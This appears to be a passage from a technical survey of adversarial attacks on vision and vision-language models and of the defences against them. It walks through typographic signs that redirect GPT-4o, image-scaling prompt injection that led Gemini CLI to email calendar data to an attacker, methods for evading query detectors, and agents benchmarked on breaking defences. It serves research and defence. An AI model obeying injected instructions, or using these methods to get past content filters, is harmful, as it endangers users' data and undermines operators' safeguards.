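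The amount of optimisation the attacker needs depends on the task. In the police-car task, the signs worked on GPT-4o 86.5% of the time with plain black and white lettering, and the colour search raised this to 92.0%. In the landing task, the colour search raised success from 25.5% to 72.8%. Word choice mattered even more there, as colour optimisation with poorly chosen words achieved only 6.3%.

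A sign designed for many views is less effective on the images used to design it but more effective on new ones. When Burbano and colleagues made a separate sign for each landing image, the success rate was 84.4% on those images and 48.4% on new ones. With the shared sign, the rates were 72.8% and 71.4%. An attacker who can't predict the camera's exact position would choose the shared sign.

These experiments do not show that attacks transfer between models, because the researchers ran a separate search for each model. They also used only a little over a hundred images in total. When they added artificial rain, InternVL's error rates on two of the tasks rose by about ten points, which is more likely due to chance than to rain helping the attacker. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) provides less evidence about vision, because its simulation gives the sign's text directly to the language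 model, without the step of reading it from a camera image.

### Transfer between languages

The original CLIP could link some French, German, Spanish and Indonesian words to their meanings, although its developers had filtered the training data for English. Goh and colleagues found no case in which it did this for a word in a non-Latin script, though it could recognise Chinese or Arabic writing as such.

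GPT-4o reads far more languages, which gives an attacker more choice. Burbano and colleagues showed it turning left in response to signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. A sign in a language that few passers-by understand is less likely to arouse suspicion. However, the researchers gave only individual examples, and the sticky notes were all in English, so there are no success rates to compare between languages.

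### How an image changes when a program shrinks it

Many vision models accept only images of a fixed size, so a program has to shrink larger ones first. An image-scaling attack exploits this step with an image that shows a person one picture at full size but becomes a different picture when shrunk.

The simplest way to shrink an image is to keep some pixels and discard the rest. Suppose a program reduces a row of 12 pixels to three by keeping the third pixel in each block of four. All 12 pixels are light, with a value of 200. An attacker changes two of them to 20, which is nearly black.

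| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 200, 200 |
| Altered row | 200, 200, 20, 200 | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 20, 200 |
| Altered row, one pixel kept per block | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Altered row, each block averaged | 155 | 200 | 155 |

Ten of the 12 pixels in the large row are still light, but two of the three in the small row are nearly black. In a real image, the program shrinks both the height and the width, so at the same ratio it keeps one pixel in 16. The attacker can therefore control everything the model receives by changing at most 6.25% of the pixels. If the image is eight times as wide and eight times as tall as the model's input, that falls to about 1.6%.

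Common methods called bilinear and bicubic interpolation combine several neighbouring pixels. They can still be vulnerable, because some pixels count much more than others and, in a large reduction, many may not count at all. The attacker starts with an innocent image S and a hidden image T, and looks for a small change Δ such that

shrink(S + Δ) ≈ T

This is much easier than fooling a neural network, because in these methods each pixel of the small image is just a weighted sum of pixels in the large one.

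### The original studies and the fixes

Xiao and colleagues demonstrated the image-scaling attack in 2019 against the resizing functions of widely used machine-learning software. *Decamouflage* (2020) proposes a way to detect the attack and illustrates the attack with a picture of a sheep that turns into a wolf when resized. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applied the attack to training data, where it can hide manipulated pictures from people who inspect the full-size files.

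In these attacks, the model receives a picture of a wolf and correctly labels it a wolf. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) therefore points out that the attack would work even on a network that resisted every adversarial example. One file can work against any number of different models as long as they receive the same shrunken image. But if another program keeps the *first* pixel in each block of the toy row, its output is 200, 200, 200 and the hidden picture does not appear.

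The fix is to use a scaling method in which every pixel affects the result. Area scaling averages each block, as in the last row of the table. The two dark pixels then become 155 instead of 20, and in a two-dimensional block of 16, a single dark pixel would lower the average only to about 189. To produce a value of 20, the attacker would have to darken almost the whole block, which people would see in the full-size image. Antialiasing, which smooths an image before sampling it, has a similar effect. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that it completely removed the attacks tested there, while reducing performance by a couple of percent. Only some popular machine-learning platforms were vulnerable by default.

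### Demonstrations against AI products in 2025

The weakness was still present in products five years later. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, used it to hide written instructions in images, so that a person saw an ordinary picture but the model received a readable message. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model is supposed to treat only as data.

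In the most serious demonstration, a user gave such an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The assistant had access to the user's calendar through another service, and a default configuration for that service approved every action without asking the user. The hidden text caused the assistant to email calendar data to the attacker. Trail of Bits also demonstrated image-scaling attacks on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company. The report shows that the attack was possible on these products, but it gives no success rates to show how reliable it was.

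The researchers first had to identify how each product resized images, using test pictures such as checkerboards and concentric circles, which different resizing methods distort in different ways. They then chose a suitable image from those they had prepared. They have released a tool that generates such images, which reduces the initial work for others, although an attacker would still have to identify the resizing method of a new product.

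Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the size of uploads and avoid shrinking them, rather than rely on a safer resizing method, because attacks exist for more methods than the three it studied. If a product must transform an image, it should show the user what the model will receive. Sensitive actions should also require the user's explicit approval. Approval seems the most important measure for an assistant that can act, since it also helps when the malicious text is visible. For a classifier that only labels pictures, antialiasing takes little computation and directly addresses the cause.

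### Cost and detection compared with pixel noise

| Attack | Fixed cost | Marginal cost | Where it can be reused | What people can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple written word | Almost none | Almost none in a file, labour in a physical place | Many models that read | The word |
| Optimised sign | Queries to the target | Printing and placing the sign | New views of similar scenes | The sign |
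| Image scaling | Identifying the resizing method | A short calculation | Any model behind the same resizing step | Little at full size, everything after shrinking |
| Noise made for one image | Collecting surrogates | Often minutes of GPU time | Some other models | Sometimes a faint texture |
| Universal noise | Hours of GPU time or more | One addition per pixel value | Many images, some other models | Sometimes a faint texture |

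A low success rate may not matter much when attempts are this cheap. If pasting a word into a photograph costs $0.001, an invented figure, and succeeds 2.7% of the time, a rate equal to GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on the sticky notes, then each success costs about $0.04. This matches the earlier estimate for M-Attack on GPT-5. The two tests are too different for a fair comparison, but they show that an attacker who faces no penalty for failing might reasonably try the crude method first.

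Physical signs, by contrast, are not scalable by Herley's definition, even if the paper costs very little, but many vehicles may pass the same sign.

Software can easily extract the words from an image but has trouble judging whether they are an attack. A filter cannot reject every image that contains text, because many ordinary photographs include signs, labels and packaging. Image-scaling attacks are easier to detect reliably, because the operator has the image before and after resizing and can check whether both show the same thing. Pixel noise contains no readable message or second picture for software to look for.

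### New attacks or old weaknesses

OpenAI believed in 2021 that typographic attacks exploited something earlier vision systems lacked. That seems right for misclassification, because an older classifier that never learned to connect the letters of "pizza" with the food should not be misled by their meaning. Goh and colleagues compare the effect to the Stroop test, in which people are slower and make more mistakes when the word and its ink color conflict, such as when "green" appears in red ink. People can take longer and still answer correctly, but CLIP made many errors.

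The attacks on robots and assistants resemble an old problem in computer security, where a program treats untrusted data as a command. Images give the attacker a new way to deliver that data. The principle behind image-scaling attacks is older still, since engineers have long known that sampling a detailed pattern too sparsely can produce a false one. By 2025 a successful attack could do more damage, because the system receiving the image could read the hidden picture and send someone's calendar to a stranger.

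## Experiments on how much defences add to an attacker's cost

Most of the attacks described so far send the target nothing until the altered image is finished. An attacker can also send trial images and learn from the model's outputs. This can work even when no public surrogate resembles the model, but every trial costs something and is visible to the model's owner. Defenders can make the trials more expensive, which raises the marginal cost m in the cost formula. They can also change the model so that fewer altered images fool it, which lowers the success rate p.

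### Learning from scores and labels

A score-based attack uses the target's confidence scores to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would calculate. The program sends the image x, then sends it again with a small change of size h in a random direction r. If f is the target's score for the correct label, a fall in f means that r is a useful direction. Averaging over n random directions gives the estimate

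∇f ≈ (1/n) · Σ [ (f(x + h·rᵢ) − f(x)) / h ] · rᵢ

The program moves the image a small step in the direction that lowers f, then repeats this from the new image. Some score-based attacks don't use a gradient. The Square Attack, for example, changes random square blocks of the image and keeps the changes that improve the score.

A decision-based attack gets only the label, which most small changes leave as it was. It therefore starts from an image that the target already misreads and works back towards the original. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval, finds the decision boundary on the line between the two. The program then looks for a direction in which the boundary is closer to the original. An early method called OPT measures the distance to the boundary in n slightly different directions and adjusts its course by

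(1/n) · Σ (d − dᵢ) · rᵢ

where d is the current distance and dᵢ is the distance after adding rᵢ. Directions that bring the boundary closer get a positive weight. Later methods only check whether each new direction is better or worse, which takes one query instead of a whole binary search.

The first decision-based attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find a small perturbation reliably. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) measured how far later attacks had reduced this number against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The last column shows how many queries still returned the label the attacker wanted to escape.

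| Attack | Size of change reached | Median queries | Still the old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | total length 10 | 9,731 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | total length 10 | 4,555 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | total length 10 | 2,873 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | total length 10 | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | 8/255 per value | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | 8/255 per value | 328 | 74% |

A perturbation with a total length of 10, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by about 6.6/255. These counts are for the point where the median perturbation had become that small, so an attacker who stopped there would have met the limit on only about half of the images.

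Score-based attacks are more realistic against some products than others. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, note that commercial vision services often return confidence scores for the most likely labels. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that a security filter would do so. Both are probably right, since companies have a reason to return scores from a paid labelling service but not from an upload filter.

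Images from query attacks can also be fragile. Panebianco and colleagues altered photographs of cats until a classifier called them dogs, then saved the results as JPEG files. After compression, the classifier kept nearly all of its confidence for at most 2.0% of the images made by two versions of an attack called SimBA, compared with 15.3% for the Square Attack and 18.7% for the researchers' own attack, which blurs its gradient estimates. Their attack stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, which leaves little margin for later processing. This fragility matters most if the finished image reaches the victim by a different route from the trial images. If the product compresses the trial images too, the attack can adapt to the compression.

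### Eight million queries or none

In the VISTA experiments, one baseline was a version of AttackVLM that refines each image with about 800 queries to the target. At that rate, 10,000 images would take 8 million queries, whereas a pure transfer attack would take none. The fees below assume $0.00127 per query, the price Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give for VISTA's queries to GPT-5.

| Attack on GPT-5 | Queries per image | Queries for 10,000 images | Fees | Success rate |
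|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM with queries | 800 | 8,000,000 | $10,160 | 3% |
| VISTA with queries | 121 | 1,210,000 | $1,537 | 97% |
| VISTA without queries | 0 | 0 | $0 | 93% |
| M-Attack | 0 | 0 | $0 | 96% |

AttackVLM costs about $34 in fees per successful attack. It is a weak baseline, so comparing it with transfer attacks makes query attacks look worse than they are. VISTA does better with fewer queries because it develops most of the attack on surrogate models.

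Even so, querying the target helped little. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, VISTA succeeded on 59% of images using 61 queries to the target, while the version that queried only a free local model succeeded on 64%. VISTA's success rate rose to 70% with 121 queries and 71% with 361. Each test used 100 images, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### When a flagged query costs more

Fees are a minor expense if the target is a filter for banned pictures. A social network may accept hundreds of holiday photographs from one account without reacting, but a few uploads that its filter flags can get the account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of a query attack as

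cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts those the filter recognises as banned content, c₀ is the ordinary cost of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. From Facebook's published rules, which impose a one-day restriction after seven violations but allow 1,000 photographs in an album, they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

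By this measure, binary search is wasteful because about half of its queries are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the task to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. An attacker can likewise start on the safe side of the boundary and approach it in small steps, so that only the last query is flagged. With two eggs, it is faster to take large steps until the first egg breaks, then small steps within the last large one. The costs below assume an interval of 1,000 steps and an invented c₀ of $0.001.

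| Search | Queries | Flagged | Cost if c_flagged = $0.10 | Cost if c_flagged = $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | about 10 | about 5 | $0.51 | $50.01 |
| Large steps, then small | up to 63 | 2 | $0.26 | $20.06 |
| Small steps only | up to 1,000 | 1 | $1.10 | $11.00 |

The best search therefore depends on how heavily the service penalises a flagged upload. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts both the boundary search and the gradient estimate to any ratio between the cost of a flagged upload and that of an unflagged one.

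Stealthy attacks save some flagged queries, but the savings are limited. On three research classifiers, a stealthy version of RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to reach a perturbation of 8/255, less than half as many as the original. A stealthy version of HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by about a third but needed more than a million unflagged queries per image. Debenedetti and colleagues concede that such attacks may not be worthwhile against real security systems.

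They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. To make a noticeable change of 32/255, the original attack needed 172 flagged queries per image and the stealthy version needed 79. If each account can be used for seven violations, the original would need 25 accounts per image and the stealthy version 12. At a made-up price of $2 per account, even the stealthy attack would cost $24 per image. This assumes an account is unusable after seven violations, but Facebook's first penalty lasts only a day, so a patient attacker might need fewer accounts.

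Transfer attacks make no flagged queries while the attacker is preparing the image, so Debenedetti and colleagues describe them as perfectly stealthy, but when one fails, the filter flags the finished image. With a success rate of p, the attacker can expect (1 − p)/p flagged uploads for each success. That is one at p = 50% and 49 at p = 2%, still fewer than the 79 for the stealthy query attack. An attacker who can choose among many images should therefore prefer even a poor transfer attack to a query attack. Query attacks make more sense for someone who needs one particular image to get through.

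### Spotting repeated queries

A query attack has to send many nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, built a detector that looks for such images. It rounds the pixel values, runs short segments of them through a one-way hash function and keeps a small set of the results as the image's fingerprint. Images that differ only slightly have mostly the same fingerprint, so the system rejects a new query if its fingerprint matches an earlier one too closely. Looking up a fingerprint takes about the same time no matter how many the system has stored.

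Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, far fewer than the thousands they needed to succeed. The Boundary Attack took longer to detect, just under 40 queries on average, because it starts from an unrelated picture. Attackers who carried on after detection had a success rate of 0%, compared with 78% to 100% against the only earlier detector. Opening more accounts doesn't help attackers avoid detection, because Blacklight compares each query with those from all users.

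This lasted until *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can infer from each rejection that two images were too similar. The method first uses rejections to learn how far apart queries must be, then makes its random changes and its steps just large enough to pass. If the system still rejects a query, the program draws another. Earlier attempts to evade detection had rotated or shifted the images at random, but changes large enough to avoid detection also disrupted the search.

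Feng and colleagues added their method to six existing attacks and tested the combinations against Blacklight and three other detectors. The best combinations succeeded almost 100% of the time on several datasets where ordinary attacks had succeeded close to 0% of the time against the best detector. Several modified versions of the detectors also failed to stop them.

Feng and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, assume that attackers can create accounts cheaply, while Debenedetti and colleagues treat new accounts as the main expense. If accounts are expensive, a detector that bans users could still deter the adaptive attack, because the attacker has to have some queries rejected to learn the detector's threshold. Panebianco and colleagues add that an ordinary firewall may detect a surge of queries whatever the images look like. A pure transfer attack avoids these defences because it sends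 each image only once, leaving no series of similar queries to detect.

### A black-box attack with a guarantee

Attacks that learn from queries usually have no guarantee of success. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, its attack succeeds within a fixed number of rounds. The attack program trains a small surrogate model to copy the target's answers on 300 images, including the one under attack and others that resemble it. It then creates an adversarial example using the surrogate and tries it on the target. If the attempt fails, the program adds the failed image and the target's answer to the training set, shrinks its search region and starts another round.

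Suppose the search starts within a radius r₀ and shrinks by a factor t each round. Let G be the steepest gradient the surrogate can have, and c the margin by which it must favour the right answer on its training images. The attack then succeeds after at most about

ln(r₀·G/c) / ln(1/t)

rounds. With the paper's values of r₀ = 0.125 and t = 0.99, and invented values of G = 10 and c = 0.1, that is about 250 rounds.

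The proof works by contradiction. After a failed attempt, the surrogate is trained to label that image as the target does, with a margin of at least c. Because the surrogate's gradient is limited, its label cannot change within a distance of about c/G of that image. If the attempts kept failing, the search region would eventually be smaller than this distance and contain no image that fools the surrogate. But the proof assumes that the program can always find such an image, so an attempt must have succeeded earlier.

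The theorem depends on that assumption, so it gives no guarantee against a model that answers correctly for every image within r₀. No attack within that radius could succeed against such a model, and the program would eventually fail to fool its own surrogate. Chistyakova and Pautov say that a user can check the assumptions in practice.

The experiments used 100 ImageNet photographs, and the attack succeeded on all of them with an average of about 490 queries each. Several other attacks also succeeded on every image, because the comparison allowed large changes. When attackers could see only the model's labels, the new attack changed the most affected pixel value by an average of 0.153 of the full range on a ResNet-50, or about 39/255. GeoDA averaged 0.180 and HopSkipJump 0.361. The new attack's average is larger than the starting radius of 0.125, so it is unclear how closely these runs match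 the theorem. The attack gives an attacker a better way to use 500 queries, but each new image needs its own search, and the changes are nearly five times the usual 8/255.

### Training on the attacks

Detectors leave the classifier as vulnerable as before. Adversarial training instead teaches it to classify altered images correctly. It first lets an attacker do the most damage possible within the budget, then adjusts the parameters to minimise the resulting loss:

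minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Solving the inner part exactly is too hard, so the training program approximates the solution by running PGD on every batch of images. With ten PGD steps, each update of the parameters takes about 11 gradient calculations instead of one. A method called free adversarial training needs less computation because it gets the gradients for the pixels and the parameters from the same calculation. It replays each batch several times so that the perturbation can grow.

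Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 network designs using the free method with a perturbation budget of 2/255. They then attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD, using that network's own gradients. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of four of these networks.

| Adversarially trained network | Unaltered images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
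| ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 45.3% | 31.5% | 13.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 68.6% | 55.2% | 40.8% | 18.5% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 68.3% | 52.5% | 36.4% | 13.7% |
| ViT-Large/16 | 72.4% | 54.7% | 36.6% | 12.6% |

The defence also makes the model less accurate on unaltered images. The ordinary ResNet-50 in Chistyakova and Pautov's tests classified 80.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so the hardened one makes about twice as many mistakes. Part of the difference may come from other details of the training.

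Hardening adds modestly to a white-box attacker's work. At 2/255, the attack made the hardened ResNet-50 misread about 48% of the images it had classified correctly. The attack works on ordinary networks nearly every time, so hardening roughly doubles the number of attempts needed for each success. At 4/255, the attack worked on 78% of those images, so each success takes less than 30% more attempts than on an ordinary network.

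The protection is much better against attacks transferred from ordinary surrogate models. The highest success rate that Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured for transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 to a hardened one was 2.2%. At that rate, an attacker would need about 45 attempts per success.

### Hardened models as surrogates

Attackers can also use hardened models as surrogates. Awad and colleagues tested whether these work better than ordinary ones by preparing attacks on four small networks and trying them on eight larger ones from a wider range of families. Every network had an ordinary and a hardened version. The attack, MIG, averages the surrogate's gradients over 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness. It takes about seven times as long as PGD. The table shows how often the targets still gave the right answer on altered versions of 2,000 photographs, so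 a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Surrogates | Hardened targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The hardened targets classified about 65% of unaltered images correctly, so attacks built with ordinary surrogates lowered their accuracy by about 17 percentage points and attacks built with hardened surrogates by about 52. Against ordinary targets, hardened surrogates had an advantage of only 6.3 points. Awad and colleagues, who have released their own models, call this a paradox because each company that publishes a hardened model protects itself but gives attackers a better tool against everyone else.

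Their explanation is that hardened networks rely on the shapes of objects, such as the head and legs of an ostrich, while ordinary ones rely more on texture. A perturbation that disrupts a shape should affect any model that uses it. The evidence is mainly example pictures showing which pixels each network relied on. Ilyas and colleagues instead traced transfer to fragile features that people cannot see. The two accounts are compatible if the larger perturbations here also break the features that survived training, which is possible because a feature is robust only up to a given perturbation size.

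The transfer tests allowed changes of up to 16/255, eight times what the networks had been trained to resist. A white-box attack at just 5/255 reduced all 36 hardened networks to below 13% accuracy. The tests therefore provide little evidence about transfer within the range that the defence covers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks from a hardened ResNet-50 at 4/255 rarely fooled an ordinary one. A hardened surrogate seems most useful to an attacker who can tolerate visible changes, or who expects the target to be hardened as well.

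### Guarantees that no attack can work

A model with high accuracy against PGD may still fail against a stronger attack. Certified defences prove that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the model's answer, whatever the attack. One family of methods calculates the range of values that each layer could produce for all perturbations up to that size. If the lowest possible score for the right label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no such perturbation can change the answer. The calculated ranges widen from layer to layer, so the check often fails even for images where no attack of that size could change the answer.

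Randomised smoothing, which Chistyakova and Pautov credit with the best current guarantees, works with any classifier. The program makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability P above one half, no perturbation of total length less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(P)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The worst case is a flat decision boundary, which noise crosses with a probability that depends only on σ and the distance to the boundary. The formula turns P back into that distance.

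With σ = 0.5 and P = 0.99, the guaranteed radius R is about 1.16 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. This would cover changing a single pixel value from black to white, but only a change of about 0.8/255 per value if spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a photograph. A perturbation that changes every value by the full budget of 8/255 has a length of about 12, ten times R. In this example, the guarantee therefore covers very few of the attacks described so far.

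The noise also makes images harder to classify, and processing many copies takes time. To be 95% confident that P is at least 0.99, the program would need 299 noisy copies that all get the same label. Chistyakova and Pautov expect such drawbacks to keep certified defences out of many products, such as services that have to screen large numbers of images for harmful content. An attacker cannot succeed within the guaranteed radius, however much they spend, but the defence may add nothing to the cost of an attack that makes a larger change.

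### Varied and randomised models

Companies could try to make their models differ so that fewer products share the same weaknesses, but using different architectures is unlikely to be enough. In experiments by Awad and colleagues, attacks made on hardened surrogates transferred better than attacks made on ordinary ones, both within and between convolutional networks and transformers. They think that adversarial training makes the networks' features more alike. If so, hardening every product in the same way would undo some of the benefit of different designs. Tramèr and colleagues built two accurate digit classifiers that shared no adversarial perturbations, but only by adding an artificial marker to the data.

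A single company could also run several models. Choosing one at random for each upload does little against a transfer attack, because the attack's success rate is then the average of its rates against the individual models. Blocking an image if *any* model recognises it as banned is more effective, because the attacker has to fool all of them. The size of the improvement depends on whether the same images fool every model.

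| Success rate on each of three models | If the same images fool all three | If the failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3% (OPS at 4/255) | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| 71.9% (OPS at 16/255) | 71.9% | 37.2% |

Independent models would multiply the attacker's cost per success by about 49 at the smaller budget, but by less than 2 at the larger one. Real models are somewhere between the two columns. Awad and colleagues report averages over pairs of models, which don't show how many images fool several targets at once. Blocking a picture whenever any one model flags it also combines the models' false alarms, so three filters that each block 1% of innocent pictures could together block up to 3%.

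Random noise in the input affects query attacks more directly. Suppose a useful change lowers the target's score by 0.001, but the noise makes the score vary by 0.01 from one query to the next. The attacker would have to repeat each query about 100 times and average the scores to reduce the noise to 0.001. A detector like Blacklight could easily recognise so many copies of the same image.

Noise is less effective when applied to a finished image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy passed 50 VISTA images through simple filters before showing them to GPT-5. Without a filter, 94% of the images succeeded. Random noise reduced this to 68%, a median filter to 64% and averaging neighbouring pixels to 56%, while JPEG compression left it between 90% and 96%. Even with averaging, the attacker would need only about 70% more attempts per success, and the attack did not account for the filters. An attacker who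 expected them could include similar blurring in the optimisation, as transformation attacks on ordinary classifiers already do with resizing and rotation.

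## Experiments on AI agents that write the attacks

An attacker can allow for a blurring filter, but somebody first has to notice the filter and rewrite the attack program. Software can already run a finished attack on another thousand images, but adapting a known attack to an unfamiliar defence, or inventing a new kind of attack, has mostly required experts. Running the attack is part of the marginal cost m, while adaptation is a fixed cost F that the attacker incurs again whenever the defender changes something important. Inventing an attack can also be expensive, but once someone publishes it, everyone else can use the invention for free.

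### Fixed test suites

Researchers first automated attacks on machine vision to catch mistakes in papers about defences. Many defences looked strong only because their inventors had tested them with badly tuned attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced part of the problem to the loss function normally used in projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks.

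Suppose a classifier's three highest scores for an image, before the softmax, are 10, 7 and 4. The top label then has a probability of about 95%, and PGD can follow the gradient towards an error. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change any of the classifier's answers. But the probabilities of the other labels become so small that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores them as zero. The gradient is then zero as well, so PGD cannot move and the classifier looks robust. Croce and Hein proposed a different loss, which for a correctly classified image is

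−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores. In the example it equals −0.5 both before and after the multiplication, so this kind of rescaling no longer stops the attack.

They also made PGD adjust its step size automatically. It starts with large steps and, if too few of them raise the loss, halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. Their test suite, AutoAttack, runs two versions of this improved PGD, another gradient attack called FAB, and the Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

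Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack (the share of images the model still classifies correctly) was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 percentage points lower. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences because it did well on all the models they tested, without tuning and with relatively little computation. But it runs the same four attacks against every defence, so it can miss a weakness that only a tailored attack would find.

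### Searching through known components

Experts who break defences often reuse the same few tricks. One deals with steps that have no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression, which rounds numbers so that a tiny change in the image often has no effect on the result. The attack program applies the compression when it calculates the model's answer, but calculates the gradient as if the compression had left the image unchanged.

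Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, put such tricks into a library and wrote a tool, A³, that looks for a good combination. The tool needs the defended model's code, and works as follows:

1. Try replacing the gradient of each awkward step, or removing layers, and keep the version of the model that is easiest to attack.
2. Test 64 combinations of attack, loss function and settings on 100 images, using the results so far to choose what to try next.
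3. Keep the best quarter, test them on twice as many images, and repeat until one is left.
4. Look for further attacks that work on the images where the earlier ones failed.

A³ found adversarial examples for 3.0% to 50.8% more of the images than AutoAttack did on 10 of 24 defences. On the other 14, it did about as well, typically in half the time. The search itself took between 40 minutes and 26 hours on one graphics card.

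| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under A³ | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong form of adversarial training | 62.8% | 62.8% | 12.7 hours |
| Adversarial training plus layers that disrupt the gradient | 64.9% | 63.6% | 3.0 hours |
| The same, with up to 30 seconds per image for each attack | 64.9% | 17.7% | 25.8 hours |
| A detector, attacked with a sequence of three attacks | 77.6% | 39.5% | 4.9 hours |
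| The same detector, with a sequence of eight | 77.6% | 26.9% | 11.0 hours |

The automatic search did better than the detector's inventors, whose hand-designed attacks had lowered the detector's accuracy to 31.6%. On two other defences, human experts did slightly better than A³, lowering accuracy to 0.16% rather than 2.31% on one and to 0% rather than 3.07% on the other, but an attacker would hardly notice these differences. A³ achieved almost nothing extra against adversarial training, probably because those models have no faulty step for it to remove.

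Yao and colleagues said that full automation could not yet produce truly new attacks. Later that year, *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) came closer. Its software assembled small attack programs at random from basic operations and tested them on a small, fast model. The best programs were simple and needed few queries against other models, including defended ones. But people had supplied the template, a random walk, and the search covered only untargeted attacks that limit the total length of the perturbation. *L-AutoDA* (2024) uses language models to design attacks of this type.

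Other researchers have automated smaller choices. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) lets software choose the attacks in a test suite. *WMAttack* (2026) attacks agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, and searches over attack settings such as the number of steps and restarts.

### What AutoAdvExBench asks an agent to do

A program search can only use components that somebody has already coded. An AI agent, a language model that can read files, run code and react to the results, might instead read an unfamiliar defence and write whatever code the attack needs. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for measuring how well agents do this.

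The researchers started with 612,495 research papers from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o reduced these to 1,652 that might describe defences. The researchers dropped papers without public code and checked the rest by hand, which left 211 distinct defences. Most of the code did not run even after hours of work, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. They ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers, since some papers describe several defences and other people had re-implemented some of the defences.

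They added 24 defences from a Google course in which students practise breaking them. These are also based on published defences, but the code was rewritten for the course to be short and easy to follow.

For each defence, the agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working function that classifies images, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of those images within the budget, which is 8/255 for colour images and 0.3 of the full range for MNIST digits. It may use any method, with no limit on time, money or failed attempts. A program then measures the defended model's accuracy on the altered images.

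A defence counts as broken if an attack cuts its accuracy to less than half of what it was on the original images, for example from 90% to below 45%. The researchers prefer to report the whole range of accuracies, because a single cut-off hides partial successes.

When asked to write attacks using each defence's paper and code, three language models broke none of the 51 published defences, even with eight attempts each. When they could see the errors and fix their code up to 30 times, the best model broke three. The researchers then built an agent that follows the steps a human expert would take. It gets the defended model running, makes its gradient available, tries FGSM and then extends this to PGD. People still supplied the plan, which the agent adapted to each defence.

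### How many defences the agents broke

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented the final version of their study at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. Its success rates are higher than those in the March preprint. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet below come from the preprint.

| Agent | Published defences broken (of 51) | Teaching versions broken (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
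| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

Using several agents helps because they break different defences. In the March results, the best single agent broke 11 published defences, but 14 were broken by at least one agent. An attacker with the code can run several agents and keep whichever attack works best.

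The preprint also records how far each agent got with the 51 published defences.

| Step completed | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended model runs | 12 | 18 | 15 | 31 |
| Gradient available | 9 | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM works | 6 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD works | 5 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly because it got twice as many defences running. It broke 35% of the defences it got running, compared with 40% for the older model. The newer model therefore seems to have improved at handling code rather than at attacking.

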